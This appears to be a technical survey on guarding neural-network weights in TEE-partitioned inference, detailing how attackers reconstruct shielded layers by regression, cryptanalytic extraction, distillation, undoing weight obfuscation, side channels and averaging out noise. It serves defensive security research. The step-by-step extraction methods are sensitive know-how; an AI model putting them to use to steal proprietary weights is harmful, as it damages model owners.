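# Output rounding, noise, label-only responses and rate limits against weight reconstruction at the secure-hardware boundary

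## What a partly shielded network reveals, and to whom

Partitioned inference runs a private neural network on hardware that belongs to someone else. One part of the network runs inside an enclave, often called a "trusted execution environment" (TEE), which is a region of the processor whose memory the device's owner and operating system should be unable to read. The other part runs outside the enclave, on a faster chip without that protection. The two parts exchange numbers during every inference, and the device's owner can record them. With enough recordings, the device's owner may be able to reconstruct the weights inside the enclave. Model owners have responded by changing which parts of the network run inside the enclave, adding random errors to the numbers, disguising or rounding them, returning only a final answer, and limiting how often anyone may query the network.

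### Weights and activations

A network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A linear layer multiplies the incoming list *a* by a table of weights *W* and adds a second list *b*, the biases, to give *Wa + b*. Training sets *W* and *b*, often at great expense, after which they stay fixed. Between linear layers is a nonlinear function that contains no secret values. In the attack literature this is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) counts a linear step and the nonlinear step after it as one layer. Work on enclaves often counts them separately, because a partition can put one inside the enclave and leave the other outside. The numbers passed between layers are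 called activations, and they change with every input.

### Why anyone splits a network

A network installed on a customer's phone can answer quickly without a connection and keep the customer's data on the phone, but it also gives the customer a copy of the weights. The survey *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) centres on this exposure. An enclave is meant to keep the weights out of the customer's reach. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the main kinds: Intel's SGX protects part of one program's memory, AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, and Arm's TrustZone, common on phones, runs a separate small system beside the normal one. The model owner can check remotely that the private part of the network is in the enclave.

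Shielding a whole network is slow because enclaves on consumer devices mostly have only the ordinary processor to compute with. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) puts the slowdown at up to 50 times. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an enclave without an accelerator on a phone-class board took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt with an eight-billion-parameter language model. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports 112 times the normal latency for full shielding, against 1.49 times for its own partitioned design.

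Splitting helps this much because most of the computation is multiplication, which can be cleanly separated from the rest. In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues report that multiplication by weights accounts for about 66% of the operations in a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and multiplication between attention matrices for another 25%. Everything else, including the nonlinear functions, accounts for less than 8%. A typical partition sends the multiplications to a graphics processor (GPU) and keeps the rest inside the enclave. *SecureInfer* (2025) reports a middling result for a design of this general type, running 4.7 times faster than the enclave alone but about twice as slow as an unprotected GPU.

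Data centres with recent hardware have little need to partition a network. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that running whole language models in enclaves reduced throughput by under 10% on server processors and by 4–8% on Nvidia's H100 GPU. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a vendor of such services, measured losses of 1–3% on the newer B200 with careful configuration and 30–40% with stock software in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). But an H100 cost about $30,000 in June 2024, according to Li and colleagues, while the consumer card they compare it with cost under $2,000 and has no enclave. Phones may also be able to avoid partitioning. The TZ-LLM design lets the enclave take turns with ordinary apps on the phone's neural accelerator, which delays the first word of an answer by 5–28% compared with unprotected running. Partitioning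 therefore looks like a remedy for a shortage of suitable hardware, and the shortage may ease. Even a fully shielded network, though, still has to release its answers across the enclave boundary.

### One inference, value by value

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the possible splits on a network of four layers, in the order linear, ReLU, linear, ReLU. Their linear layers are convolutions, which reuse a small set of weights across an image. The example here uses plain linear layers and invented numbers. The input is (1, 2). Layer 1 has weight rows (1, −1) and (2, 1) and biases (0, −1), so its outputs are 1×1 − 1×2 = −1 and 2×1 + 1×2 − 1 = 3. Layer 3 has weight rows (2, 1) and (1, −0.5) and biases (0.5, 0). The label is the position of the largest final number.

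| Value | Numbers | Layers 2 and 3 in the enclave | Layers 3 and 4 in the enclave, label returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 2) | visible | visible |
| After layer 1 (linear) | (−1, 3) | visible, enters the enclave | visible |
| After layer 2 (ReLU) | (0, 3) | inside, but easy to compute | visible, enters the enclave |
| After layer 3 (linear) | (3.5, −1.5) | visible, leaves the enclave | inside |
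| After layer 4 (ReLU) | (3.5, 0) | visible | inside |
| Label | first class | visible | visible, leaves the enclave |

The boundary is where values pass between the enclave and the untrusted side. An exposed activation is an intermediate value that the untrusted side sees there, and the shielded block is the set of consecutive layers inside the enclave. In both arrangements, the untrusted side holds the weights of layer 1 but not those of layer 3. Shielding layer 2, a ReLU, hides nothing in this example, because the attacker knows its input and can compute its output.

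### What the attacker can do

The attacker is the person who holds the device, or malicious software that controls its operating system. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang and colleagues mention that an attacker can read whatever lies outside the enclave by scanning memory or monitoring the bus, the connection between chips. Their attacker is curious but follows the protocol. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) assume a stronger attacker, who can intercept and change all traffic between the enclave and the GPU and who knows everything about the architecture and protection scheme except the secret keys. An attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack around it is called adaptive. Both groups assume the enclave itself is secure, so they do not consider leaks through timing or power use, which a separate literature covers.

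The device's owner can usually choose the network's inputs easily. Some designs restrict this. Huang and colleagues describe enclaves with exclusive access to a sensor, so the data bypass the operating system, though the owner can still choose what to put in front of the camera. A boundary in the middle of the network gives the attacker more freedom, because they can send the enclave a list of values that the earlier layers could not have produced. To prevent this substitution, the enclave must check the outside chip's work. Two partition systems, Soter and TSQP, mix in test vectors whose correct results the enclave already knows, but Saini and colleagues found a way to identify those vectors and evade the check.

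The attacker can also repeat queries. A query is one input submitted to the shielded block or model, together with the response. Zhang and colleagues allow their attacker fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples and call this practical. It may be practical for some attackers, but when the attacker holds the device, no service operator charges for queries or monitors traffic, and only the enclave can enforce a limit.

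### Three attacks and what each one recovers

A regression attack solves for a layer's weights from observed pairs of inputs and outputs. If layers 2 and 3 of the example are in the enclave, the attacker has to find the first row of layer 3, (*w*₁, *w*₂), and its bias *b*. The input (1, 2) gives the equation 3*w*₂ + *b* = 3.5. The inputs (2, 0) and (3, 1) give 2*w*₁ + 3*w*₂ + *b* = 7.5 and 2*w*₁ + 6*w*₂ + *b* = 10.5. Subtracting the equations gives *w*₁ = 2, *w*₂ = 1 and *b* = 0.5, which are the hidden values. The same three queries also determine the second row. A layer with *n* inputs needs *n* + 1 sufficiently different queries. If the responses contain errors, the attacker collects more equations than unknowns and takes the least-squares fit.

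Cryptanalytic extraction deals with blocks in which nonlinear steps separate several hidden linear layers, so no single set of linear equations describes the whole block. The attacker chooses queries that exploit the network's mathematical structure, such as the points where a ReLU switches between zero and a positive slope. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compare this to attacking a cipher by feeding it chosen messages. For ReLU networks, the attack proceeds layer by layer. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes versions for raw numerical outputs and for hard labels, which give only the predicted class.

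In distillation, the attacker submits many inputs, records the responses and trains a substitute network to reproduce them, which requires no algebra. If the network is partitioned, the attacker can build the initial substitute by copying the exposed layers and filling the gaps from a public model.

The most ambitious goal is to obtain the stored weights. Jagielski and colleagues explain why this is impossible for many networks from inputs and outputs alone. Multiplying all the weights and the bias entering a ReLU neuron by a positive number, and dividing the weights leaving it by the same number, changes no output. Functional recovery, which means finding weights that compute nearly the same function, remains possible. Shi and Fu (2026) report the two kinds of recovery separately in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*. Four of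 their runs, on target blocks computing at limited precision, ended with a median output error below 5%, but none of the four reproduced every stored weight. A lone linear layer whose inputs and outputs are both visible cannot be rescaled this way, so regression finds its stored values up to rounding.

Distillation usually aims for a copy that makes similar predictions, which is a lesser goal than recovering the exact weights. Fidelity measures how often or how closely the copy's outputs agree with the target's. High fidelity on everyday inputs is weak evidence of high fidelity on unusual ones, but a copy that works on everyday inputs may be enough for a thief who wants to stop paying for the model. A defence that protects the exact weights can therefore still fail to protect what the model owner sells.

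### Where each defence can go

Choosing which layers to shield comes before every other defence because it determines which values cross the boundary. The enclave can then add noise, a random error that stays in the returned value. If it returns 3.7 when the true activation is 3.5, the later layers compute with 3.7, which may reduce accuracy. Rounding also leaves an error, but that error is always the same for a given activation. The enclave can apply noise or rounding wherever it returns numbers.

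A mask is a secret random value that the enclave adds before data leave and removes on return. To have the GPU multiply an activation *a* by *W* without seeing *a*, the enclave sends *a + m*, receives *W(a + m)* and subtracts *Wm*. With *a* = (0, 3) and *m* = (5, −2), the GPU sees (5, 1). For the weight row (2, 1) it returns 11, and the enclave subtracts 8 to get the correct 3. The mask itself does not reduce accuracy. Practical systems first convert the numbers to integers and compute modulo a large prime, which lets a fresh random mask conceal the activation completely. Saini and colleagues, like others, call these masks "noise", so they can be confused with noise that is never removed.

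Masks are useful only where the enclave sends work out and takes the result back. They hide activations, but the GPU must still receive the weights *W* in some form, so Zhang and colleagues do not count Slalom, which introduced masking, as a defence against model theft. Later systems also scramble the weights they send out, with mixed success. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) undid one such scheme without any queries, matching at least 99.92% of the scrambled weight vectors to their counterparts in a public model.

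Label-only output works only where the enclave produces the network's final answer. In the arrangement with layers 2 and 3 inside, the chip that runs layer 4 needs the numbers (3.5, −1.5) and could not compute its result from the message "the first is larger". Zhang and colleagues checked 24 Android apps and found that all of them returned only a label. They treat a fully shielded network with label-only output as the best protection a partition can achieve. But if the scores behind the label have already passed through ordinary memory, they are exposed even though the app shows only the label.

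Query limits can be enforced at any boundary if the counter sits inside the enclave and survives a restart. Online services can also monitor for suspicious queries, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) list alongside altered outputs and restricted access in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*. Monitoring is much harder on a device that can stay offline.

### Why experiments without an enclave count as evidence

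Many extraction experiments use no enclave and simply send inputs to a network, or to a piece of one, and read the outputs. The results are relevant to enclaves because a shielded block with visible inputs and outputs offers the same kind of interface. Carlini and colleagues named secure inference among the settings their work covers. Shi and Fu caution that their attack does not reach models behind online services that accept and return text, because such an interface exposes neither the inputs nor the outputs of an inner block. A partition that exposes activations on both sides of the block does provide that access.

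Carlini and colleagues assume a known architecture, arbitrary inputs, complete outputs and 64-bit arithmetic, and an enclave might deny any of the last three. In the more recent *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) relax some of these assumptions. They limit the size of the inputs, observe only the output for the last token and test arithmetic down to 16 bits. They point out that if no permitted input can switch a ReLU neuron, it stays permanently on or off and queries cannot isolate it. An enclave that accepts only genuine activations could increase the number of such neurons. This may matter little to the attacker, since a copy needs to agree with the original only on inputs the enclave accepts.

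Masks are a more serious problem for the analogy. An attack that works on plain activations is not evidence about masked ones until the attacker has found a way to remove the mask. In other respects the device's owner has an advantage over the customer of an online service, because the owner already has the exposed layers and the private network often began as a public one.

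## Keeping the nonlinear steps in the enclave, with or without their linear neighbours

Nearly all of a network's secret weights are in its linear layers, which are also the slowest for an enclave to compute. A designer can leave those layers outside the enclave with their weights disguised, or bring some of them inside and accept the delay. The table lists four layouts, ordered from the least work for the enclave to the most.

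| Inside the enclave | What the attacker sees | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear steps only | Linear layers with disguised weights | Undo the disguise |
| One linear layer | Its inputs and outputs | Solve linear equations |
| A linear layer and its ReLU | The inputs, and the outputs after ReLU | Solve linear equations using the positive outputs |
| A linear layer, a ReLU and a second linear layer | The inputs of the first layer and the outputs of the last | Separate neurons that the second linear layer has mixed |

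### Disguised weights outside the enclave

Shielding only the nonlinear steps leaves the weights outside the enclave exposed unless they are disguised, which the literature calls obfuscation. Zhichuang Sun and colleagues proposed an early version for image networks in *ShadowNet* (2020). The enclave masks the input to a linear layer, the untrusted processor applies a transformed set of weights, and the enclave restores the true result and computes the nonlinear step.

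The disguise has to take little computation to undo, or sending the work out of the enclave would save nothing. A convolutional layer consists of filters, each of which is a list of weights. Zhang and colleagues describe how ShadowNet generates one random mask for every five filters, adds one of the masks to each filter, appends the masks to the set of filters and shuffles everything. Since the GPU receives the masks along with the filters, it also computes what each mask contributes to the output. The enclave then only has to subtract the right contributions and restore the order.

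Sending the masks to the GPU also lets an attacker recover the filters. Suppose a filter is (0.1, −0.2) and its mask is (5, 3). The GPU holds (5.1, 2.8) and (5, 3) in its list, and subtracting the second from the first gives the filter. Zhang and colleagues subtracted every pair of entries. Trained weights vary much less than the random masks, so a difference with a small variance had to be either a filter or the difference between two filters with the same mask, and they could easily discard the latter. A layer with 100 filters has 120 entries, which makes only 7,140 pairs. To restore the order, they matched each recovered filter to the closest filter in the same layer of the public network from which the private one had been trained, and gave it that filter's position.

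Zhang and colleagues say in their main text that the attacker can recover 95% of the obfuscated weights. In their appendix, the figure refers to the filters' positions, of which they recovered more than 95%, and they describe the removal of the masks as complete. They then trained each recovered network on a limited number of labelled queries. Over 12 combinations of network and dataset, the copies were on average about 4.3 times as accurate as copies made from labels alone, which is as well as an attacker would do with no protection in place. For the image classifier ResNet18 on a dataset with 100 categories, the copy reached 78.5%, the unprotected network 81.6% and a label-only copy 15.4%. The attack did worse on AlexNet, an older network, with one of the smaller datasets, where the copy reached 36% and the unprotected network 77%. Zhang and colleagues attacked their own implementation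 of the obfuscation, but a real enclave would not have stopped the attack, because it uses only ordinary queries and what the GPU holds.

### Matching weights by direction

That attack depended on a particular feature of ShadowNet. At USENIX Security 2025, Wang and colleagues presented ArrowMatch, an attack that works against a whole family of disguises. Each column of a weight matrix can be drawn as an arrow with a length and a direction. Most disguises that need little computation shuffle the columns, multiply each column by a secret number, or do both. Shuffling changes the order of the arrows but not their directions. Multiplying a column *w* by a positive number *s* changes only its length, because the cosine of the angle between *sw* and any other vector *u* is *s*(*w·u*) / (*s*|*w*||*u*|), and *s* cancels.

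The attacker still needs something to compare the directions with, and can use the public model from which the private one was made. Model owners usually fine-tune a public model on their own data, which barely changes the directions of its columns. Wang and colleagues measured this change by cosine distance (one minus the cosine). The average distance between a fine-tuned column and its public original was 0.0006. The second-closest public column was at a distance of 0.80 and a random one at 0.995, so each disguised column has one clear match in the public model.

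ArrowMatch pairs every exposed column with the nearest public column, which reveals the shuffle. It then rescales the exposed column to the public column's length. Finally, the attacker corrects the remaining errors in length by fine-tuning the rebuilt network on labelled data less than 1% the size of the original training set.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on the language models BERT-Base, GPT2-Base and GPT2-XL and the image model ViT-Base. The largest, GPT2-XL, has 1.5 billion parameters. They used seven datasets and five disguises, including ShadowNet. In the tests for which they report it, ArrowMatch found the right position for at least 99.98% of columns. The copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as label-only copies, compared with 1.70 times for an unprotected network. These ratios are lower than those of Zhang and colleagues partly because several of the tasks have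 only two or three possible answers, so even a poor copy is often right. On a sentiment task, the copy of GPT2-XL protected by ShadowNet scored 94.95%, the same as the unprotected model, while the label-only copy scored 66.97%. Wang and colleagues say their released scripts take between one and two and a half hours per model on two workstation GPUs.

One of the five schemes, TSQP, trains the private model to be unlike the public model it was built from. ArrowMatch still reached 1.64 times the label-only accuracy against it. Wang and colleagues explain that pushing the two models further apart would have reduced accuracy too much, because the private model relies on what the public one has learned. They accept that the simpler disguises may be good enough for a model trained from scratch, since ArrowMatch needs a related public model.

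### Attempts to repair the disguise

Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak, which changes the direction of each column in a layer. It forms a secret combination *v* of all the columns and replaces each column *w*ᵢ with *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ*v*, with secret numbers *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ, before shuffling. To undo this for a batch of inputs *X*, the enclave computes one extra product, *Xv*, and subtracts the right multiple of it from each output. ArrowMatch's copies of models protected by ArrowCloak were only 1.10 times as accurate as label-only copies.

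The repair, ArrowCloak, lasted about a year before Liu and colleagues undid it without queries in August 2026. Every disguised column contains some multiple of the same vector *v*, so *v* stands out when the attacker analyses the whole matrix. Liu and colleagues found *v* with a standard matrix factorisation, removed it, matched what was left of each column to the public model and fitted the remaining numbers. The rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs.

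They also rejected the argument that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as "learning with errors", a problem many cryptographic systems rely on, is to solve. Wang and colleagues had rewritten their own scheme to look like that problem. A proof would instead have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors.

Adding more secret directions weakens the attack of Liu and colleagues but gives the enclave more to compute. On BERT-Base with the sentiment task, agreement fell from 95.5% with 64 directions to 48.1% with 512, which is no better than guessing between the task's two possible answers. With 512 directions, the attack still found 99.98% of the column positions. BERT-Base works with vectors of only 768 numbers, so correcting for 512 directions takes about 2 × 512 × 768 = 786,432 multiplications for each token. The enclave could compute a square layer of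 that width itself with only 768 × 768 = 589,824.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, explain why designers keep returning to such fragile schemes. Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the matrix well. But the enclave would then have to correct the output by computing *XR*, where *R* is the matrix of random numbers, and this is as much work as computing *XW*. Masking activations raises a similar difficulty. Some designs avoid it by preparing a fixed set of masks in advance, which Saini and colleagues showed can be exploited.

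According to Zhou and colleagues, disguises that take little enough computation to be practical combine four operations: shuffling columns, scaling them, masking a few scattered weights, and adding masks confined to a few directions. Even together, these leave much of each column's direction intact. Their attack, Collapse, lines up several disguised copies of the same weights, uses them to find and remove the masks, and fine-tunes the result on a small labelled set. It gets the copies because the enclave in many designs changes its secret keys periodically. This is meant to stop an attacker from accumulating evidence, but each change gives the attacker another disguised copy of the same weights.

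Zhou and colleagues report extracting high-fidelity copies from ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. Xiong et al. reported only 1.49 times normal latency for LoRO, but its disguise now looks broken. Zhou and colleagues add two further operations, which mix the columns with each other and disturb the rows. These reduce the copies' accuracy to the label-only level on average. Zhou and colleagues tested the new scheme only against the original form of Collapse, and they do not claim that it would survive an attack designed for the new scheme.

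### ConvShatter

Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, propose ConvShatter, a different disguise for convolutional networks. It generates several random filters for each layer and subtracts a secret combination of them from every real filter, so that the real filters point away from their public originals. It then adds decoys and shuffles both the filters and the input channels within them. The GPU applies all the filters, and the enclave adds back the missing combination and restores the order. The disguise does not reduce accuracy. Throughput averages 71% of what the same enclave and GPU achieve without it, compared with 56% for *GroupCover*, an earlier scheme that mixes groups of filters.

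In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, attackers' copies were 0.56 times as accurate as label-only copies. The ratio was 1.14 for GroupCover and 1.95 for ShadowNet. A ratio of one is perfect protection, and no disguise can really do better, because an attacker can always ignore the disguised weights and start from the public model. The 0.56 means that the recovered weights were a bad starting point for the attack tested. The five schemes that ArrowMatch broke had looked just as strong, with ratios between 0.62 and 0.68 when Wang and colleagues trained copies directly from the disguised weights.

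Zheng and colleagues include an attack that aligns filters by cosine similarity, but they neither test nor cite ArrowMatch, and the attacks on ArrowCloak came out months later. No outside group appears to have tested ConvShatter. The preprint also looks unfinished, because its abstract contains a note to insert the real figure for the reduction in overhead.

The published algorithm gives some reason for doubt. In the efficient version, every filter in a layer uses the same secret coefficients, so the same combination is subtracted from each. Taking the difference between two disguised filters cancels that combination and leaves the difference between the two true filters, much as happened with ShadowNet. ArrowCloak's weakness was also a term shared by every column. An attacker would still have to identify the decoys and undo the shuffling of the channels, and nobody seems to have published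 an attack that does so.

### Bringing linear layers inside

If the disguises are unreliable, the designer can move a linear layer into the enclave with its weights undisguised. The attacker then sees only the layer's inputs and outputs. The layer computes *y* = *Wx* + *b*, where *x* has *d* entries. Its *i*-th output is *y*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the *i*-th row of *W*. For each output, a query gives the attacker one equation in *d* + 1 unknowns (the *d* weights in *w*ᵢ and the bias *b*ᵢ).

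To solve for all the rows together, the attacker appends a 1 to every input and stacks *d* + 1 of these extended inputs as the rows of a square matrix *A*. The corresponding outputs form the rows of a matrix *Y*, and the unknown weights and biases form a matrix Θ with one column for each output coordinate, so *Y* = *A*Θ. If the extended inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then *A* has an inverse and the only solution is Θ = *A*⁻¹*Y*. With fewer than *d* + 1 queries, the attacker could not determine Θ, because some change to the weights and biases would leave every observed output the same.

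A layer with 4,096 inputs therefore needs 4,097 independent pairs, however many outputs it has. With 4,096 outputs, it has 4,096 × 4,097 = 16,781,312 weights and biases, and the 4,097 responses contain exactly that many numbers. An attacker who can choose the inputs needs only subtraction, because an input of all zeros returns *b* and an input with a single 1 returns *b* plus one column of *W*. In a language model, such a layer processes each token separately, so a few long documents could supply enough pairs.

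Genuine activations may vary too little to make *A* invertible, or may leave it so close to singular that small rounding errors cause large errors in the recovered weights. This protects the stored weights better than it protects the model's behaviour, because the undetermined part of *W* affects only directions in which the inputs never vary.

Including the ReLU changes the outputs to *y*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ). The attacker learns from a zero only that the hidden sum was not positive. A positive output equals the hidden sum, so the attacker can discard the zeros for each neuron and solve the same equations with the remaining outputs. Take a neuron with weights (2, −1) and bias 1. The inputs (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3) return 2, 4, 1 and 0. Going from the first input to the second raises the output by 2, so the first weight is 2. Going from the first to the third lowers it by 1,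 so the second weight is −1, and the bias must be 1. The fourth output can't be used in the equations, but it is consistent with these values, which give a hidden sum of −2.

The attacker therefore needs more queries because of the ReLU. If each neuron is positive for about half of the inputs, 4,097 useful equations take roughly 8,200 queries, and the same queries work for all the neurons. A neuron that is positive only 1% of the time takes around 410,000 random queries, but an attacker who can choose inputs needs far fewer. Once they find one input that makes the neuron positive, small steps from that input in each of the *d* directions keep the neuron positive and supply the remaining equations. If a neuron is never positive on any permitted input, the attacker can replace it with zero.

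Other nonlinear functions protect the weights little better. Sigmoid and tanh never give the same output for two different inputs, so the attacker can invert them and then solve linear equations for the weights. Rounding limits this, because both functions flatten out for large inputs, where nearby inputs become indistinguishable after rounding. GELU, common in transformers, can give the same negative output for two different inputs, but each positive output comes from only one input.

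### A second linear layer

The equations change when the enclave also contains the next linear layer. Each output is now a weighted sum over all the hidden neurons, *y* = *V* max(0, *Wx* + *b*) + *c*, so the attacker no longer sees any neuron by itself. For example, a block with one input and two neurons might compute *y* = 2 max(0, *x*) − 3 max(0, *x* − 1). Between 0 and 1 only the first neuron is on, and the output rises with slope 2. Above 1 both are on, and the output falls with slope −1. A regression that uses inputs from both ranges fits a single line to a bent graph, so it is wrong almost everywhere. A regression that uses only inputs above 1 recovers the slope of −1, but not the separate contributions of the two neurons, 2 and −3.

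The same happens in a full-sized block. As long as the same neurons stay on, the output is a linear function of the input, and regression recovers the slope. The slope combines both layers' weights across every active neuron, and many different pairs of layers would produce it. With thousands of neurons, there are also far too many on-off patterns to fit one by one. Even a complete set of outputs leaves the order and scale of the neurons undetermined.

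Plain regression is therefore no longer enough to recover the weights, and this is the first of the four layouts in which the shielded block's structure gives real protection against it. That protection is limited because cryptanalytic extraction can separate the neurons by looking for the bends, and it has recovered blocks of this kind from transformers.

### The cost in speed

A second linear layer adds a great deal of multiplication to the enclave's work. Consider a transformer block that expands 4,096 numbers to 16,384, applies a nonlinear function and reduces them to 4,096 again. An enclave that holds only the nonlinear function evaluates it 16,384 times per token, while one that also holds both linear layers must do about 134 million multiplications per token as well.

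Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that enclaves compute about 30 times more slowly than GPUs. By that estimate, moving a tenth of a network's arithmetic into the enclave makes the whole network almost four times slower, and moving half makes it more than 15 times slower, not counting the time spent passing data between the two. In their tests with an Intel SGX enclave, latency rose steadily with the share of the computation done inside it.

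Wang and colleagues timed complete models on a desktop computer with SGX and an older consumer GPU. The table gives the average time per input in milliseconds.

| What runs in the enclave | ViT-Base | GPT2-Base | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear steps, with undisguised weights outside | 227 | 485 | 4,341 |
| Nonlinear steps and the reversal of TSQP | 230 | 493 | 4,382 |
| Nonlinear steps and the reversal of ShadowNet | 305 | 670 | 6,042 |
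| Nonlinear steps and the reversal of ArrowCloak | 324 | 725 | 6,394 |
| The whole model | 778 | 1,779 | 23,290 |

Shielding all of GPT2-XL took more than five times as long as shielding only its nonlinear steps, a wider gap than for the two smaller models. Even the fastest setup uses an enclave and is much slower than an unprotected GPU would be. With ArrowCloak, undoing the disguise took 41% of the running time and the GPU's computation only 16%. The measurements do not include a layout with just a few linear layers in the enclave, which would presumably fall between the last two rows.

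Limited memory adds to the delay. *Amulet* (2025) describes designs that load a model into the enclave one slice at a time and reports that the repeated crossings can raise latency by orders of magnitude. On phones, Wang (2026) found that reserving protected memory, reading the encrypted weights and decrypting them can add 11.6 seconds before an eight-billion-parameter model produces its first word. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) describes the existing disguise schemes as either slow, because they enter the enclave so often, or fast but insecure.

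### Leaks from the activation functions

All four layouts assume that the attacker learns about the enclave's computation only from the values that cross the boundary. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, showed that this can be false for the nonlinear steps. Many activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, use a standard exponential routine. To save time, the routine follows different instructions for very large, very small and ordinary inputs. The enclave encrypts its memory, but the operating system still manages that memory and can observe which parts the enclave uses and in what order. An attacker who controls the operating system can therefore tell which range an activation function's input fell into.

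The attacker changes the network's inputs and watches for the point where the routine switches from one range to another, which reveals the value of a hidden sum at that point. Each such value gives a linear equation in the neuron's weights and bias, so the attacker can again use regression, without seeing any outputs.

Spielman and colleagues tested the attack on a real SGX enclave containing a whole network with 11 inputs, built with a Google software library for small devices. They recovered all the first layer's weights and biases with an average error below 1%, using about 20 queries per weight after an initial calibration. With 55 queries per weight, the values were accurate to more than five decimal places. If the layer's outputs had been visible before the activation function, 12 queries in total would have been enough. The attack recovered only some of the weights in deeper layers,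 and only under particular conditions.

The network was tiny by current standards, and the attacker needed full control of the operating system, which a device's owner often has, as well as knowledge of the enclave's code and the network's architecture. The architecture may not stay secret. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) timed individual instructions inside SGX and recovered network architectures with 93.6% to 97.3% accuracy, depending on the software library. ReLU does not use the exponential routine, but some implementations choose between zero and the input with a conditional instruction, which could leak in a similar way.

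Nobody appears to have tried this attack on a partitioned network. In principle it would be most damaging to a block with two linear layers, because it would reveal the neurons before the second layer mixes them. Rounding the outputs or returning only a label would not prevent it. Activation functions would prevent it if they performed the same steps and accessed the same memory whatever their input, as careful cryptographic software already does. Intel leaves this to the developers of the enclave's software, and Spielman and colleagues found that widely used machine-learning libraries often do not do it.

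## Fresh random noise on exposed activations, and averaging it away

If an enclave returns the exact outputs of a single undisguised linear layer, an attacker can recover the layer's weights by solving linear equations. The enclave can make those equations inexact by adding an error to every number it returns. In the simplest version, it draws a new, independent error for each number from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which is roughly the typical size of an error. Unlike a mask, which the enclave later subtracts, this error stays in the output.

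### Averaging repeated responses

Suppose the attacker submits the same input *k* times. The true output *y* stays the same, so the responses are *y* + *e*₁, …, *y* + *e*ₖ. Their average is *y* + (*e*₁ + … + *e*ₖ)/*k*. The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of the errors has variance *k*σ². Dividing the sum by *k* divides its variance by *k*², leaving σ²/*k*. The typical error of the average is therefore σ/√*k*.

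Halving the error takes four times as many queries and gives one more correct binary digit. Reducing noise from 0.01 to 0.0001, a factor of 100, takes 100² = 10,000 repeats of each query. Revealing a layer with 4,096 inputs would then take about 41 million queries instead of 4,097, or more than 11 hours at 1,000 queries a second.

Repetition also works when the service returns only labels. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) studies a service that sorts inputs into two classes with a single linear rule and deliberately gives the wrong label with probability ρ. The attacker can repeat each query and take the most common answer. The paper proves that 8/(1 − 2ρ)² × ln(*q*/δ) repeats of each query are enough, where *q* is the number of queries the attack needs without noise and 2δ is the accepted chance of failure.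 With *q* = 900, ρ = 0.4 and a 2% chance of failure, this is about 2,300 repeats per query, or about two million queries in total.

In practice, Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed far fewer queries. They tested a linear classifier with 64 inputs, trained on images of digits. With 40% of the labels wrong, an algorithm built for noisy labels found the direction of the hidden weights to within 0.0001 using 36,546 queries. Another algorithm took 900 queries when all the labels were right. At Amazon's prices, the noise raised the cost of the theft from $0.09 to $3.65. These experiments used final labels, not activations, and a linear classifier is much simpler than a modern network.

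### Regression without repeats

With numerical outputs, the attacker can avoid most of those 41 million queries by varying all the inputs at once. Suppose a neuron has weights (2, −1) and bias 0, and the attacker submits (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The true outputs are 1, 3, −3 and −1, but the enclave returns 1.1, 2.8, −3.1 and −0.9. To estimate the first weight, the attacker multiplies each response by the first entry of its input and averages the results, which gives (1.1 + 2.8 + 3.1 + 0.9)/4 = 1.975. The same calculation with the second entries gives (1.1 − 2.8 − 3.1 + 0.9)/4 = −0.975 for the second weight. Both estimates are off by 0.025, although every response was off by 0.1 or 0.2 and the attacker never repeated an input.

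Least squares does the same with any sufficiently varied set of inputs. If the *N* inputs form the rows of a matrix *X* and one neuron's responses form a list *y*, the estimate of its weights, leaving out the bias, is (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*. The errors have covariance σ²(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹. If the entries of the inputs vary independently around zero with variance 1, and *N* is much larger than the number of entries *d*, then *X*ᵀ*X* is close to *N* times the identity matrix, and the typical error in each weight is about σ/√*N*.

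With fewer queries the error is somewhat larger, σ/√(*N* − *d* − 2) for normally distributed inputs and an unknown bias. A layer with 4,096 inputs therefore takes about 14,100 queries to reach an error of 0.0001 in each weight when the noise is 0.01. At 1,000 queries a second, that takes 14 seconds instead of 11 hours. This is faster because each response now contains information about every weight of a neuron.

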